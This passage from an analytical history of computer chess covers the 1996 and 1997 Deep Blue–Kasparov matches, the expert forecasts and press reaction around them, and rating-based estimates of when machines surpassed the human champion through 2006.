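The new machine, Deep Blue, was ready just in time for a six-game match in Philadelphia. It searched about 100 million positions a second, twice what the team had forecast three months earlier. According to Chabris, expert predictions ranged from a 4–2 win for the machine to the fairly common hope of a 6–0 win for Kasparov, and the match had attracted surprisingly little publicity.

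On 10 February Deep Blue won the first game in 37 moves. A reigning world champion had never lost to a computer at the standard time limit of forty moves in two hours. At the critical point Deep Blue gave up a pawn to break up Kasparov's pawns and let its queen in behind them, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move". He then attacked its king, but the machine took pawns and defended until he resigned. Many commentators blamed Kasparov's poor defence, but he said the computer had played flawlessly from the 23rd move.

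More than 100 journalists, photographers and camera crew came to the second game. The ACM, which sponsored the match, later estimated that the free publicity in the United States was worth over $125 million in advertising. Deep Blue's win in the opening game was a historic first, but it would have been less startling to anyone who considered the ratings, because a machine much weaker than Kasparov could have won a game. A player rated 250 points below the opponent has an expected score of 0.19 per game. If a quarter of the games are draws, that player will win at least one game in a six-game match about one time in three.

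Kasparov won the second game in six hours with slow strategic play that the machine could not match. The next two games were draws, and he needed a sacrifice to save one of them. With the score at 2–2, he offered a draw on move 23 of the fifth game because he was short of time. Deep Blue's evaluation slightly favored Kasparov, but the IBM team refused because they wanted to see the game played out and learn from it. Deep Blue then made a series of weak moves and lost. In the sixth game Kasparov boxed in its pieces until they could barely move, and he won the match 4–2.

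The final score made the match look more one-sided than it had been. *Chess Master Beats Computer* (Maclean's, 1996) called it a "resounding victory" and concluded that the human mind would probably keep its lead in most things for the foreseeable future, "perhaps even chess". Viswanathan Anand, who had lost a title match to Kasparov a few months earlier, joked, "I wonder what we were all worried about." Sports Illustrated ran a comic piece in the voice of the defeated computer, partly reprinted in Afflictor's *The Computer Will Be Unbeatable In Five Or 10 Years*.

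Experts were less reassured about the long run. In the same Maclean's article, Marsland predicted that humans would stay ahead for another five or ten years, which was four to nine years too long but much closer than his 1991 answer. Chabris wrote that Kasparov's comeback had ended the predictions of doom "at least temporarily", but that most computer experts and grandmasters still expected a computer to defeat him or a successor comprehensively.

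Deep Blue's score of 2 out of 6 implies a rating about 120 points below Kasparov's, though with only six games the margin of error is more than 200 points either way. If each extra ply of search added 200 points, Deep Blue needed to examine 11 million positions a second to equal him. It examined nine times that many and still lost. At 100 points a ply it needed 160 million, and its actual speed was rather less than that. The result therefore fits 100 points a ply better, and by that figure the machine did not need to become much faster to equal Kasparov.

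Deep Blue's builders knew it was unfinished. The first batch of chess chips had a serious bug, so the team had to order a second version before it could assemble the full machine. The team had the complete computer for only about two weeks before the match, with time for one semiformal test, and the program still tended to fail about once every four hours. Joseph Hoane, the programmer who moved the code to the new computer, was reworking the program's main routines four days before the first game. "We did six months of work in just two months," he said. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster whom IBM had hired to help with openings and chess knowledge, said they had only begun to teach it the game. In practice games, he and the team had found more improvements than they had time to make.

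IBM had kept Benjamin's work secret before the match, but Chabris described all of this in *Games* magazine in July 1996. Hoane thought he and Hsu could make the machine search up to five times as many positions a second. A fivefold increase is worth about 0.9 ply, or 90 rating points at the lower rate. That is three quarters of the gap implied by the 4–2 score, before counting any chess knowledge Benjamin might add to the program. Kasparov had already said he was willing to play a rematch. Chabris expected one in early 1997 and wrote that Kasparov "may find himself pushed to the wall".

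## May 1997: the rematch and the reaction to it

IBM's team started work on a stronger machine within weeks of losing in Philadelphia. In early March 1996 C.J. Tan, the project's manager, wrote a page and a half of possible improvements, according to *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997), a New York Times article based on interviews with the team. The list covered the hardware, the stored openings and endings, and how the program scored positions. The rematch began in New York on 3 May 1997, nearly 15 months after the first match.

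### What changed between the matches

The machine became about twice as fast. According to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), a thesis on the match and its influence, Hsu designed a new version of the chess chip, and the team combined 480 of the new chips with 30 general-purpose processors. Some reports from 1997 give 512 chips and 32 processors. In an interview for Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell said the machine searched 100 to 200 million positions a second, depending on the position. The figure usually given is 200 million, the top of that range. The machine typically searched 12 to 16 plies ahead, and 40 or more along a few lines.

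At 100 rating points for each extra ply of search, doubling the speed was worth about 39 points. The score in Philadelphia had implied that Deep Blue was about 120 points weaker than Kasparov, so the extra speed closed only about a third of the gap. The doubling was also much less than the fivefold increase that Hoane had thought possible in 1996.

Any further gain had to come from better openings and better scoring of positions. By 1997 the program considered up to 8,000 features of a position, and the team had set most of them by hand. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster who had helped before the first match, worked on this full time from August 1996. He played many positions against the machine and filled notebooks with its weaknesses, and Hoane then wrote code to address them.

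One weakness concerned rooks, which are strongest on a column with no pawns in the way. Deep Blue gave a rook credit for such a column only once the column was open, so it exchanged pawns too early to open the column. Benjamin saw that the rook was already well placed behind the pawns. The program needed to give the rook some credit before the exchange, so that it could wait for a better moment to make it.

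Other ideas failed, including an attempt to adapt a program that detected similarities between genetic patterns so that Deep Blue could recognise positions like those in earlier grandmaster games. Moving a single piece by one square can transform a position, and nobody could find a useful definition of similarity. In February 1997, a fault in the new chip made the program count a queen that wasn't on the board. The team had fixed it by mid-March, which left about seven weeks to test the complete machine, compared with two before the 1996 match. Three more grandmasters spent the last two months working on Deep Blue's openings.

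### A secret opponent

Very little of this was public. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account of the match, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat (1997) name only two things that outsiders knew beforehand, that IBM had remade the chip and that Benjamin was working on the program. A smaller version called Deep Blue Junior toured the country playing exhibitions, but Kasparov had no recent games by the full machine to study.

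That was a serious handicap, because grandmasters prepare for a match by looking for weaknesses in an opponent's recent games. The Deep Blue team could do this with Kasparov, whose games were in commercial databases, and they tuned the machine's openings to the ones he was likely to play. Tan's list had included ways to disguise the machine's strategy. Fine reported for MSNBC, in *Deep Blue wins in final game of match*, that in ordinary competition opponents would have had access to the machine's earlier games and the team could not have altered the program during the event. Under the rules of this match, IBM could adjust it between games. Daniel Sleator, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon, complained to Fine that research projects do not usually work under "such a cloak of secrecy".

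The secrecy also meant that forecasters' latest public evidence of Deep Blue's strength was more than a year old. Kasparov had improved since then. He had just scored 8½ out of 11 against elite opponents at Linares in Spain, and his rating had reached a record 2820. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, most experts expected him to score at least four points out of six.

He had scored exactly four points in Philadelphia, so this forecast did not allow for any narrowing of the gap. Lake (1997), writing in a University of Alberta newspaper, admitted that he had predicted 4–2 for Kasparov even though everybody knew that the program was stronger than before. Under the rating formula, if the gap was still 120 points and half the games were draws, Deep Blue had about a 5 per cent chance of winning the match. Allowing only for the program's extra speed, which was public knowledge, reduces the gap to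 about 80 points and raises the chance to 13 per cent. An outsider who did this calculation would still have backed Kasparov, but would not have thought a loss very unlikely.

Not everyone was confident that Kasparov would win. *Taking on Deep Blue*, a Christian Science Monitor editorial published with the match tied at one game each, reported that some in the chess world wondered whether the odds now favored the machine. Campbell, who knew what the team had done, thought the match would most likely end in a draw, and he still expected that when the last game began.

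### Six games

Kasparov won the first game. He kept all his pieces in his own half of the board, and he gave up a rook for a less valuable piece and a pawn because he believed computers misjudged such exchanges. Benjamin was disappointed, since the machine had played much better in tests. Many people now predicted a rout, and The Independent, a British newspaper, reported that the computer still appeared "to be no match for Garry Kasparov".

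In the second game, on 4 May, Kasparov chose a closed position, in which blocked pawns hem in the pieces and leave little to calculate. Programs had tended to play aimlessly in such positions. Deep Blue instead gained space and slowly restricted his pieces until he resigned. People following on the Internet then discovered that he could have forced a draw by giving check indefinitely. His advisers waited until lunch the next day to tell him. He said later that he had never before resigned a drawn position.

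The next three games were draws. Kasparov had the better position in each and missed at least one win in the fourth, but the machine defended well. By then he was visibly dejected, and after the fourth game Schaeffer and Plaat felt that in his own mind he had already lost.

The sixth game, on 11 May, lasted about an hour. On his seventh move Kasparov pushed a pawn when he should have moved a bishop first. Keene (1997), in *How Kasparov lost*, a column in the Spectator, pointed out that a reference book he and Kasparov had written together in 1989 condemned the pawn move. Deep Blue sacrificed a knight, trapped Kasparov's king in the middle of the board and won his queen. Kasparov resigned after 19 moves, and Deep Blue won the match by 3½ to 2½.

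Accounts of the mistake differ. Most observers thought that Kasparov had simply played two moves in the wrong order, and Chabris wrote in *Brave New Chess World* that Kasparov's spokesman later confirmed this. But Michael Khodarkovsky, one of Kasparov's advisers, told the New York Times that it was a gamble that the computer would avoid giving up material (Weber 1997, *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*). According to the British magazine Standpoint, Hsu came to a similar view in his book on the project. If they are right, Kasparov lost the deciding game partly because he relied on an outdated idea of how the machine played.

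### The coverage

A year earlier, Deep Blue's first win over Kasparov had appeared on page A32 of the New York Times, as the columnist Charles Krauthammer complained in Time's *Kasparov Deep Blue Funk*. The 1997 match was major news before it began. Newsweek put it on the cover as "The Brain's Last Stand" and described Kasparov as the hope of humanity. IBM had prepared a press room for 90 people but accredited more than 300, so the press room moved to half of the building's top floor. Spectators paid $25 to watch on screens in an auditorium that held 500, and five of the six games sold out. CNN broadcast hourly updates, and millions followed the moves on IBM's website.

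Kasparov's win in the first game drew a fairly casual reaction, since it was his third straight win against the machine. Coverage increased sharply after he lost the second game. After the final game, the story was on front pages around the world and filled nearly the whole front page of the Independent in London.

IBM estimated that the match brought it $500 million in free publicity, twice its reported estimate for the first match. It also counted over three billion "impressions", each being one instance of a person seeing or hearing about the match. Both figures come from IBM, which staged the match, so they are better evidence of its satisfaction than of the public's interest. Schaeffer and Plaat report that IBM's share price rose by more than $4 after the second game and by more than $10 in all, to a record high. They do not separate the effect of the match from that of other news about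 the company.

On late-night television, David Letterman and Jay Leno joked about things Deep Blue still couldn't do, such as jump over a fence or go on a date, and Letterman said people could always pull the plug. Three years later, a marketing survey found that Deep Blue was about as well known as Batman.

Newspapers offer only indirect evidence of what the public had expected. Most readers who bet on the winner on The Washington Post's website chose Kasparov, according to a note beside the paper's front-page report, Chandrasekaran's *Kasparov Proves No Match for Computer* (1997). The note gives no numbers, and the readers chose to take part, so the result is weak evidence of what people in general expected. The reaction of the audience in New York is better documented. They gave Kasparov standing ovations and, after the fifth game, greeted the Deep Blue team with both cheers and boos.

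### Who was surprised, and by what

The different groups had expected different things, and the result surprised them in different ways.

| Group | Expectation beforehand | Main surprise |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Kasparov to win, if they had a view | Meaning: what his defeat implied about people and computers |
| Press | a contest over human superiority | Meaning, then the manner of the second game |
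| Grandmasters | a comfortable win for Kasparov | Manner: the machine's strategy, then his collapse |
| Computer chess researchers | a machine champion eventually, but not yet | Date, and the quality of the second game |
| Deep Blue's builders | a close match, perhaps a draw | Manner: the second game and the ending |

Researchers' recorded forecasts are the best test of whether the result came early. Hoekenga writes that most of those who had followed the machines' progress knew a victory was only a matter of time. Schaeffer and Plaat, who worked in the field, write that most of the computer chess community did not yet expect it. Both can be true, because the median forecast in the 1989 Edmonton survey was around the year 2000. A typical researcher could have been confident that a machine would win and still have been surprised that it happened in 1997.

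David Levy, who had answered 2014 in that survey, told Chandrasekaran in New York that it was "an amazing victory".

Campbell and his colleagues were the least surprised by the date. They had once hoped to win as early as 1992, five years before they did.

It is harder to say that the date surprised the general public, because few people had any date in mind. Fine interviewed Carol Haunton, a Manhattan caterer who had taken little interest in chess until the match, when she began following the nightly reports on Kasparov's progress. She found the result "hard to take", but nothing in her account suggests that she had made a forecast that turned out to be wrong. For people who came to computer chess through this match, the forty years of earlier progress were only background to the news.

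#### The machine that seemed to have a plan

The second game astonished people who knew chess more than the final result did. Chabris writes that it shocked the commentators, the audience, Kasparov and even the machine's developers. Everyone had expected Deep Blue to calculate well, but not to manoeuvre patiently in a blocked position, and several grandmasters said they would have taken it for a strong human player. Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor who studied how people relate to computers, thought the wider public had noticed too. She said the difference from 1996 was a greater recognition that the computer "played more like a person", in a comment that MIT News' *Here & There* reprinted from the Arizona Republic.

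One move above all convinced Kasparov that something was wrong. Deep Blue could have won material with its queen, as he expected any computer to do, but it made a quiet bishop move that left him without counterplay. When asked after the third game whether he suspected human intervention, he compared the move to Diego Maradona's illegal goal against England in 1986, which Maradona had attributed to the hand of God.

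Schaeffer and Plaat explain how Deep Blue chose the move without human help. The program first ranked the queen move highest. A deeper search showed that Kasparov would get good play in return for the lost material, so the queen move's score fell. The drop triggered a longer search, about 15 minutes instead of the usual three, which found that the bishop move kept the advantage without that drawback. Kasparov thought that a machine able to find the bishop move could not have missed the draw at the end of the game, but the bishop move was within the range of its search and the draw was a few plies beyond it.

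Kasparov's computer adviser, Frederic Friedel, tested the machine's moves on Fritz, a commercial program that he described as 1,000 times less powerful. Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue about 80 per cent of the time within a minute or so. It found most of the others when he let it run for six to eight hours, but it never found about 1 per cent, even with hints. Friedel attributed Deep Blue's play to its programming rather than its speed.

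The six-to-eight-hour test was far too short to rule out speed as the explanation. By Friedel's own ratio, Fritz would have needed about 50 hours to match three minutes of Deep Blue's calculation, and 250 hours to match the 15 minutes it spent on the bishop move. The Deep Blue team did agree with Friedel that better chess knowledge was the main improvement, and the rating estimate above also suggests this, since the extra speed added so little to the rating.

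IBM's people gave conflicting descriptions of Deep Blue. Hoane said it was not an artificial intelligence project in any way and that the machine played through sheer speed of calculation. Tan said, "we programmed it to play like a grandmaster." During the match, IBM refused to show Kasparov the records of the machine's calculations. He received the record of the second game afterwards, but his spokesman said it lacked the information they needed. Chabris reports that the official appeals committee and nearly all independent observers found no evidence of cheating.

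When the match ended, Weber found the grandmasters in New York almost speechless at how badly Kasparov had played. Patrick Wolff, a former American champion, called it psychological weakness he would never have expected from Kasparov. Some of the surprise in the next day's papers was therefore about a great player's collapse, which no one could have predicted from a chart of computer ratings. Keene even argued that Kasparov had defeated himself by letting the machine's calculating ability overawe him.

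#### What his defeat was supposed to mean

In 1989 Kasparov had said that a computer able to beat the world champion would also be able to write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. He was arguing that no computer would ever beat the champion. Anyone who accepted the connection had reason to be alarmed in 1997, because Deep Blue's win implied that computers could do those other things too.

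The most alarmed of the well-known columns was Krauthammer's *Be Afraid* (1997), a Weekly Standard article reprinted in the Washington Examiner. He passed quickly over the final score, because a simple mistake in the opening had decided the last game, and thought the second game was far more important. He argued that by playing in a way experts could not tell from human play, Deep Blue had passed a version of the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine counts as intelligent if a questioner can't distinguish its answers from a person's. He acknowledged that Deep Blue's test covered only chess, but if calculation alone could produce what looked like intuition there, he saw no reason it couldn't do so elsewhere.

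Even so, he thought a more general machine intelligence might take decades, and self-awareness perhaps a few centuries. He feared where the trend led but did not claim that it had sped up.

Many commentators argued the opposite, that the result meant very little. Hubert Dreyfus, a Berkeley philosopher and long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, said on television the next day that it had no significance for whether computers would become intelligent like us. He thought success in a game with fixed rules revealed nothing about how a computer would do in a world without them. In an interview with Hoekenga ten years later, he said that seeing Deep Blue as a step towards human intelligence was like calling an ape's climb up a tree a step towards the moon.

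The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott didn't share the fear, but he wasn't impressed by the reassurance either. He considered Deep Blue "a little bit intelligent" and a small step towards something more flexible. Looking back, he found it strange that so many writers had rushed to tell readers they needn't worry about computers being able to think. *Into the Deep Blue Yonder*, an essay on the match, accuses IBM of similar "counter-hype" for insisting that its machine had no insight and would mainly be useful for things like traffic control.

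A few writers welcomed the result. In *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov*, Arquilla (1997) expected people and intelligent machines to live in harmony and help each other. Lake called Deep Blue's win a triumph of human ingenuity.

Kasparov (2010) writes in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that people in artificial intelligence were pleased with the attention but dismayed by Deep Blue, because their predecessors had dreamed of a champion that thought like a human. McCarthy had felt much the same when he paid Levy for their bet in 1978.

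### The case that it was overblown

Kasparov recalls that part of the public was surprised only that humans could still compete with computers, given how powerful ordinary desktop machines were by 1997. These people had noticed the growth in computing power and, if anything, overestimated how much this had improved chess programs.

Schaeffer and Plaat blamed the press for exaggerating the match into a story about a technological monster. They agreed the match was a milestone, but a small one compared with the practical problems AI researchers were trying to solve. They also thought Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to use his chances. Lev Alburt, a former American champion, dismissed the event as a show. He said 100 grandmasters could beat Deep Blue, and offered to bet $10,000 on one who was not in the world's top 50.

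The day after the match, the journalist Mark Crowther wrote in his chess newsletter that Kasparov, who was already talking about a proper contest, had not grasped "that this WAS the real match" (quoted in *Kasparov vs. IBM's Deep Blue*, a page on a chess history website). Kasparov had agreed to the terms, the prize money and the time limits, and he had not objected to IBM's sponsorship when he won in 1996.

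Later accounts have tended to make the result sound more surprising than it was. The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* calls it "utterly unexpected", and IBM's company history page, *Deep Blue*, describes a "resounding victory". The machine won by a single point, and its own builders had expected a close match. Experts who made forecasts before the match were confident that Kasparov would win, but only by about two points in six games.

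Keene thought six games were too small a sample for IBM to claim victory over the human brain and then withdraw. Kasparov asked for ten more that autumn, with access to the machine's earlier games and someone other than IBM in charge. IBM declined, and Deep Blue never played another match. Campbell said later that the team had shown a computer could beat the champion in a match and that it was time to move on to other research.

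## 1997 to 2006: what the ratings say about when machines passed the champion

Deep Blue never played another match, so the six games of May 1997 are almost the only evidence of how strong the finished machine was. It won two, drew three and lost one, which is too narrow a margin to show that it was the better player.

### What six games can show

The rating formula turns Deep Blue's score into a rating difference:

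3.5 / 6 ≈ 0.583

400 × log(0.583 / 0.417) ≈ 58 rating points

The best single estimate is therefore that Deep Blue was 58 points stronger than Kasparov. How far to trust it depends on how much the results varied from game to game. The six results (1, 1, ½, ½, ½ and 0) have a standard deviation, or typical distance from their average, of about 0.344. The average of six games varies less than a single game does, by a factor of the square root of six:

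0.344 / √6 ≈ 0.140

A 95 per cent range extends about 1.96 times that far in each direction, which puts Deep Blue's expected score per game between 0.31 and 0.86. That corresponds to a rating between about 140 points below Kasparov's and 310 points above it. Even this range is rough, because six results are too few to measure the spread properly and the calculation treats the games as independent, although Kasparov's dejection after the early games probably affected the later ones.

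If Kasparov was playing at his rating of 2820, Deep Blue's strength could have been anywhere from 2680, the level of a strong grandmaster, to 3130, far above any human before or since. A player exactly as strong as Kasparov would win a six-game match against him about 39 per cent of the time, assuming they drew half their games.

More games would have narrowed the range only slowly. If Deep Blue had kept scoring 58 per cent with the same mix of results, it would have needed about 66 games before the range excluded equal strength with Kasparov. The ten extra games that Kasparov asked for would have brought the total to 16, and the range would still have run from 60 points below him to 190 above.

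People who knew the machine were cautious in judging its strength. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, calculated a performance rating of about 2875 but warned against taking it too seriously because the sample was so small. In his 1997 review of the forecasts, Levy asked whether Deep Blue was now stronger than Kasparov and concluded that it "clearly belongs to the world's top four", with Kasparov, Karpov and Anand. The evidence supports about as much as that, since Levy's conclusion does not require ranking Deep Blue above Kasparov.

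Vladimir Kramnik, who succeeded Kasparov as champion, writes in his foreword to *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018), a history of human-computer chess matches, that he is convinced Kasparov was still much the stronger player and lost because his nerves failed. While preparing for a match planned for 2001, Kramnik went through the 1997 games with the commercial program Fritz on his laptop. Where a move needed deep calculation, Fritz chose the same move as Deep Blue nine times out of ten. Where it needed positional judgement, Fritz usually chose a slightly better one. Kramnik writes that he "was shocked". His comparison is useful evidence about Fritz, but that program came several years after the match, so the comparison does not show how Deep Blue compared with the programs of 1997.

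### The Swedish list

By 2003 the SSDF list drew on about 90,000 games, so small samples aren't a problem. *A closer look at chess scalings*, an online analysis of the same data, starts the series in 1984 with a rating of 1631 for the Novag Super Constellation, which ran on a 4 MHz processor. By 2006 the leading program, Rybka 1.2, had reached 2902, an average gain of 58 points a year.

AI Impacts compared the rating of each year's best chess program with a straight-line trend. Between 1984 and 2018, it found no jump worth ten years of progress. The only smaller jump it considered notable was worth four years and came in 2008, eleven years after Deep Blue's victory.

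Part of the 2008 jump came from the Swedish testers moving some programs from a 1200 MHz computer to a much faster one, at about the time a new version of Rybka took the lead. Katja Grace, quoted by AI Impacts, found that the average program on the list gained 120 points. Four years of progress at the average rate is a little over 200 points, so the faster computer probably accounts for about half of the jump. Two other rating lists that hadn't changed their hardware also recorded large jumps, so better software must have contributed too. Regan (2014), in *The New Chess World Champion*, attributes part of Rybka's improvement to Larry Kaufman, who adjusted how it scored positions by testing each change in play.

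Because Deep Blue was never on the list, these findings would be the same if it had been 500 points above the trend.

### How far ahead of the PCs was Deep Blue?

Hsu's team at IBM tested its chips against commercial programs. Early in 1997, a single chip won all ten games against two of the best programs available, even though a hardware bug had slowed it to about the speed of the fastest PC program. In another 30 games, the team used either one chip or Deep Blue Junior, which ran on a single workstation. The chips scored 95 per cent over all 40 games, which Hsu converts to a lead of 300 to 500 rating points.

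He adds that this figure "has no bearing on the real playing strength", because the chips had repeatedly exploited the same few positional weaknesses in the PC programs, which a grandmaster might not have. Still, the first ten games suggest that Deep Blue's advantage did not come only from speed.

An estimate based on speed alone is similar or somewhat lower. Deep Blue was roughly 1,000 times as fast as a PC program, enough to search nearly four plies deeper. *Deep Blue (chess computer)*, an encyclopedia article, cites Levy and Newborn's estimate that each extra ply adds 50 to 70 rating points, which makes the difference 190 to 270 points. At 100 points a ply, it would be about 390.

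Results against people support the same conclusion. Jeff Sonas, a statistician who rates chess players, collected games between leading programs and rated humans. In *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise* (2003), he reports that the programs had a performance rating of 2444 between 1995 and 1997. The Harvard Cup, an annual contest between American grandmasters and mostly PC programs, gives a similar figure. The programs scored 12½ out of 36 in 1995, a performance of about 2440 if the grandmasters' ratings averaged 2550, and the games were fast, which usually favours computers. Deep Blue Junior, by contrast, scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working for IBM, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. That implies a rating above 2700, and the full machine was stronger.

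A lead of 300 to 500 points equals five to nine years of progress at the Swedish list's average rate. If the testers had been able to include Deep Blue, the list might have contained a jump close to AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. But special-purpose machines had been ahead of PC programs since the 1980s, so Deep Blue didn't gain that lead all at once. It is fairer to compare it with the machines that held the lead before it.

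Levy's correction converts Deep Thought's 1990 American rating of 2552 to about 2400 on the international scale. A gain of 50 points a year would bring that to 2750 in 1997, the same rating that Müller and Schaeffer put at the head of their chapter on the two Kasparov matches. Deep Blue was two and a half years ahead of that trend if Hsu's figure of 2875 is right, and nearly eight years ahead if its strength was at the top of the 95 per cent range.

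Starting the trend from Deep Thought gives the opposite answer. In 1988 it had a performance rating of over 2650 on the American scale across 25 games. A trend from there reaches about 2950 by 1997, which would put Deep Blue below it. Regan similarly notes that on Moravec's graph, Deep Blue's 2700 to 2750 falls well below the line through the earlier machines. The ratings are too imprecise to show whether Deep Blue was above or below the trend, but a jump of ten years looks unlikely.

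### From playing programs to playing people

The Swedish list is hard to use for dating when machines passed the champion for a different reason, its weak link to human ratings. When the association cut every rating by 100 points in August 2000, its chairman, Thoralf Karlsson, explained that the list's overall level had until then been based on 337 games against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. He thought people might have learned to play better against computers since those games, or that a list of programs might exaggerate the differences between them, but he did not know which.

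Sonas gave two reasons for the exaggeration. Searching 17 moves ahead instead of 15 is a big advantage against another program but a smaller one against a human, who doesn't look nearly as far ahead. Programmers could also buy older programs, play thousands of games against them and find holes in their stored openings. He estimated that better hardware and software together added about 70 points a year on the Swedish list. Earlier in the same ChessBase series, he reported that the leading programs had gained only about 30 points a year against people over fifteen years.

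The gains against people were also less regular. The programs' performance rating rose by about 200 points between 1995–97 and 1998–2000, then by only 62 over the next three years. This may partly reflect which people they played. Sonas (2003) found in *Computers vs computers and humans* that strong programs did worse than expected against much weaker opponents and better than expected against players rated above 2600. Still, the smooth line on the Swedish list is better evidence of steady progress against other programs than against grandmasters.

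### The later matches

Five years after Deep Blue's victory, it was still unclear whether the champion or the best machine was stronger. In October 2002 Kramnik, then champion, played Deep Fritz in Bahrain. He led 3–1 after four games, but blundered a piece in the fifth and lost the sixth after a risky sacrificial attack. The match ended 4–4.

Kasparov drew 3–3 with Deep Junior, another commercial program, in New York in early 2003. He won the first game and lost the third. According to FIDE's *Surprise Draw Ends Man vs Machine Match 3:3* (2003), he was pressing for a win in the last game when he unexpectedly offered a draw. The computer's team declined, then agreed two moves later. That November he drew 2–2 with a version of Fritz.

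In *Man vs Machine*, written a month before that last match, Sonas (2003) counted seven drawn events in a row between leading programs and players rated 2700 or higher. He saw "absolutely no evidence" that computers had overtaken the top grandmasters. In a database of 742 games, the programs were doing better each year against weaker players but had stopped improving against those rated above 2550. He thought the two sides might still be deadlocked in ten years.

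Sonas was right that the machines had no proven lead, but the drawn matches were weak evidence that they had stopped gaining. The three matches of 2002 and 2003 had only 18 games in total, and a 9–9 score leaves the rating difference uncertain by about 110 points either way. The machines could have made several years of progress within that margin.

His expectation also resembled earlier predictions that had failed. In an interview that Müller and Schaeffer quote, Campbell recalled people predicting that the rating curve would level off at 2200. When machines passed 2200, people raised the predicted plateau to 2400, and then to 2500.

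The balance shifted towards the machines soon afterwards. At a team event in Bilbao in 2004, three programs scored 8½ points out of 12 against grandmasters, and ChessBase (2004) reported that the event had ended "fairly disastrously" for the human side. In 2005 Michael Adams, a leading British grandmaster, drew one game and lost five against the machine Hydra. Kramnik, the reigning champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz in 2006. Hsu had hoped in 1999 that a desktop machine with a new chip of his might beat the champion as early as 2000.

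| Match | Machine's score | Rating lead implied by the score | Machine's move quality | Opponent's move quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue–Kasparov, 1997 | 3½–2½ | 58 | 2850 ± 190 | 2585 ± 260 |
| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2002 | 4–4 | 0 | 3055 ± 140 | 2885 ± 155 |
| Deep Junior–Kasparov, 2003 | 3–3 | 0 | 2855 ± 275 | 2750 ± 305 |
| Fritz–Kasparov, 2003 | 2–2 | 0 | 2955 ± 175 | 2475 ± 395 |
| Hydra–Adams, 2005 | 5½–½ | 417 | 3160 ± 115 | 2825 ± 175 |
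| Deep Fritz–Kramnik, 2006 | 4–2 | 120 | 2985 ± 160 | 2740 ± 265 |

The last two columns are ratings that Regan calculated from the moves alone. By this measure the machine outplayed its opponent in all six matches, including the three it drew, but the margins of error overlap in every match except the one against Adams. The method may also favour machines, because it uses a program to judge the moves.

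Six games can be enough to show which player is stronger if the score is one-sided, as it was in Hydra's match against Adams. The range calculation works less well for such an extreme score, but even the lower end of the range puts Hydra about 200 points ahead of him. For Kramnik's loss in 2006, the range for the machine runs from 15 points below him to about 310 above, so that match alone does not quite rule out that the two were equally strong.

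The match format was another reason for the champions to do worse than their ratings suggested. Sonas found that computers scored progressively better as a match against one person went on, but not as a tournament went on. He attributed this to fatigue, which normally affects both players in a match between humans. Kramnik's collapse after four games in 2002 fits the pattern.

### 1997 or 2006?

AI Impacts gives two dates for when machines passed the human champion. On its page on historic trends, it says that chess AI became superhuman with Deep Blue's win in 1997. On its page on the human performance range, it gives 2006, when Rybka's rating of 2902 on the Swedish list exceeded Kasparov's peak of 2851. Ratings are a better test of strength than a single match, provided that the machine and human ratings are comparable.

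The computer and human ratings are only loosely comparable. Rybka's lead over Kasparov's peak was 51 points, about one year's progress, and the correction of 2000 was twice that. The top program on the list had passed 2800 by July 2003. Without the correction it would have been above 2900, so a program would have passed Kasparov's peak in 2003 or earlier. Sonas, however, suspected that the list had begun to drift upwards again. If it was another 100 points too high by 2006, Rybka was still below Kasparov's peak and would have needed about another year to reach it.

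The hardware, however, is a reason to date the crossing earlier. The list's leading programs were still running on 1200 MHz computers, and Rybka would have been stronger on the faster machines already on sale. *A closer look at chess scalings* uses the same list and puts the crossing in 2005, with Shredder 9.

Kramnik describes a period of 10 to 15 years in which people and machines were close in strength. He thought beating a top program was difficult but still possible in 2006, and that people had no chance by about 2010. Giving a single year for when machines became stronger is therefore too precise. A machine first won a match against a champion in 1997. By 2006, machines had also won more decisive matches and passed Kasparov's peak on the Swedish list, so the case that they were stronger no longer depended on one short match.

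The choice of date changes which forecasters look good. These are answers from the 1989 Edmonton survey, scored against both:

| Answer in 1989 | Predicted year | Error against 1997 | Error against 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 1994 | 3 years early | 12 years early |
| Kaufman | 1995 | 2 years early | 11 years early |
| Median | about 2000 | about 3 years late | about 6 years early |
| Mean of finite answers | 2005 | 8 years late | 1 year early |
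| Levy | 2014 | 17 years late | 8 years late |

The typical expert's forecast was slightly too late if machines passed the champion in 1997, and too early if they did so in 2006. Kasparov said in 1989 that no computer would beat the world's best player before the end of the century. He was wrong about a match, but may have been right about which side was stronger. The survey's question could have meant winning a match or being the stronger player, so we can't tell from it whether the field as a whole expected machines to pass the champion too early or too late.

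### Stronger machines, less attention

The 1997 match drew the most attention of these contests, although it was one of the weaker demonstrations of a machine's superiority. *Beyond Deep Blue* (Newborn, 2011) calls it the largest Internet event up to that time. IBM then declined a rematch and retired the machine, so the most famous computer player was not available for matches that might have settled whether machines had passed the champion.

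Interest did not disappear immediately. In February 2003 ChessBase (2003) called Kasparov's match with Deep Junior a gigantic event "drawing world-wide attention", though the company sells chess programs and had a commercial reason to say so. But Sonas assumed that year that many people would be surprised to learn that computers had not yet surpassed the top grandmasters. People who thought Deep Blue had settled the question in 1997 had little reason to follow a match in 2005.

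Adams's defeat drew less public attention than Kasparov's. Even Newborn, who had organised computer chess tournaments since the 1970s, left the games from Adams's match out of his book on the milestones since Deep Blue, which included only Kasparov's and Kramnik's games against machines. He called the decision difficult because the match was perhaps the first major one in which an engine had thoroughly beaten a top grandmaster.

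The programs kept improving. In 2009, one running on a mobile phone scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament against human players. By the end of 2014, Regan estimated the best program's rating at about 3300, almost 450 points higher than any living person's, and anyone could buy the program for less than $60. With that gap, the rating formula predicts that the best human would score about 7 points in 100 games against it.

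## Why a steady rise in rating produced a sudden result

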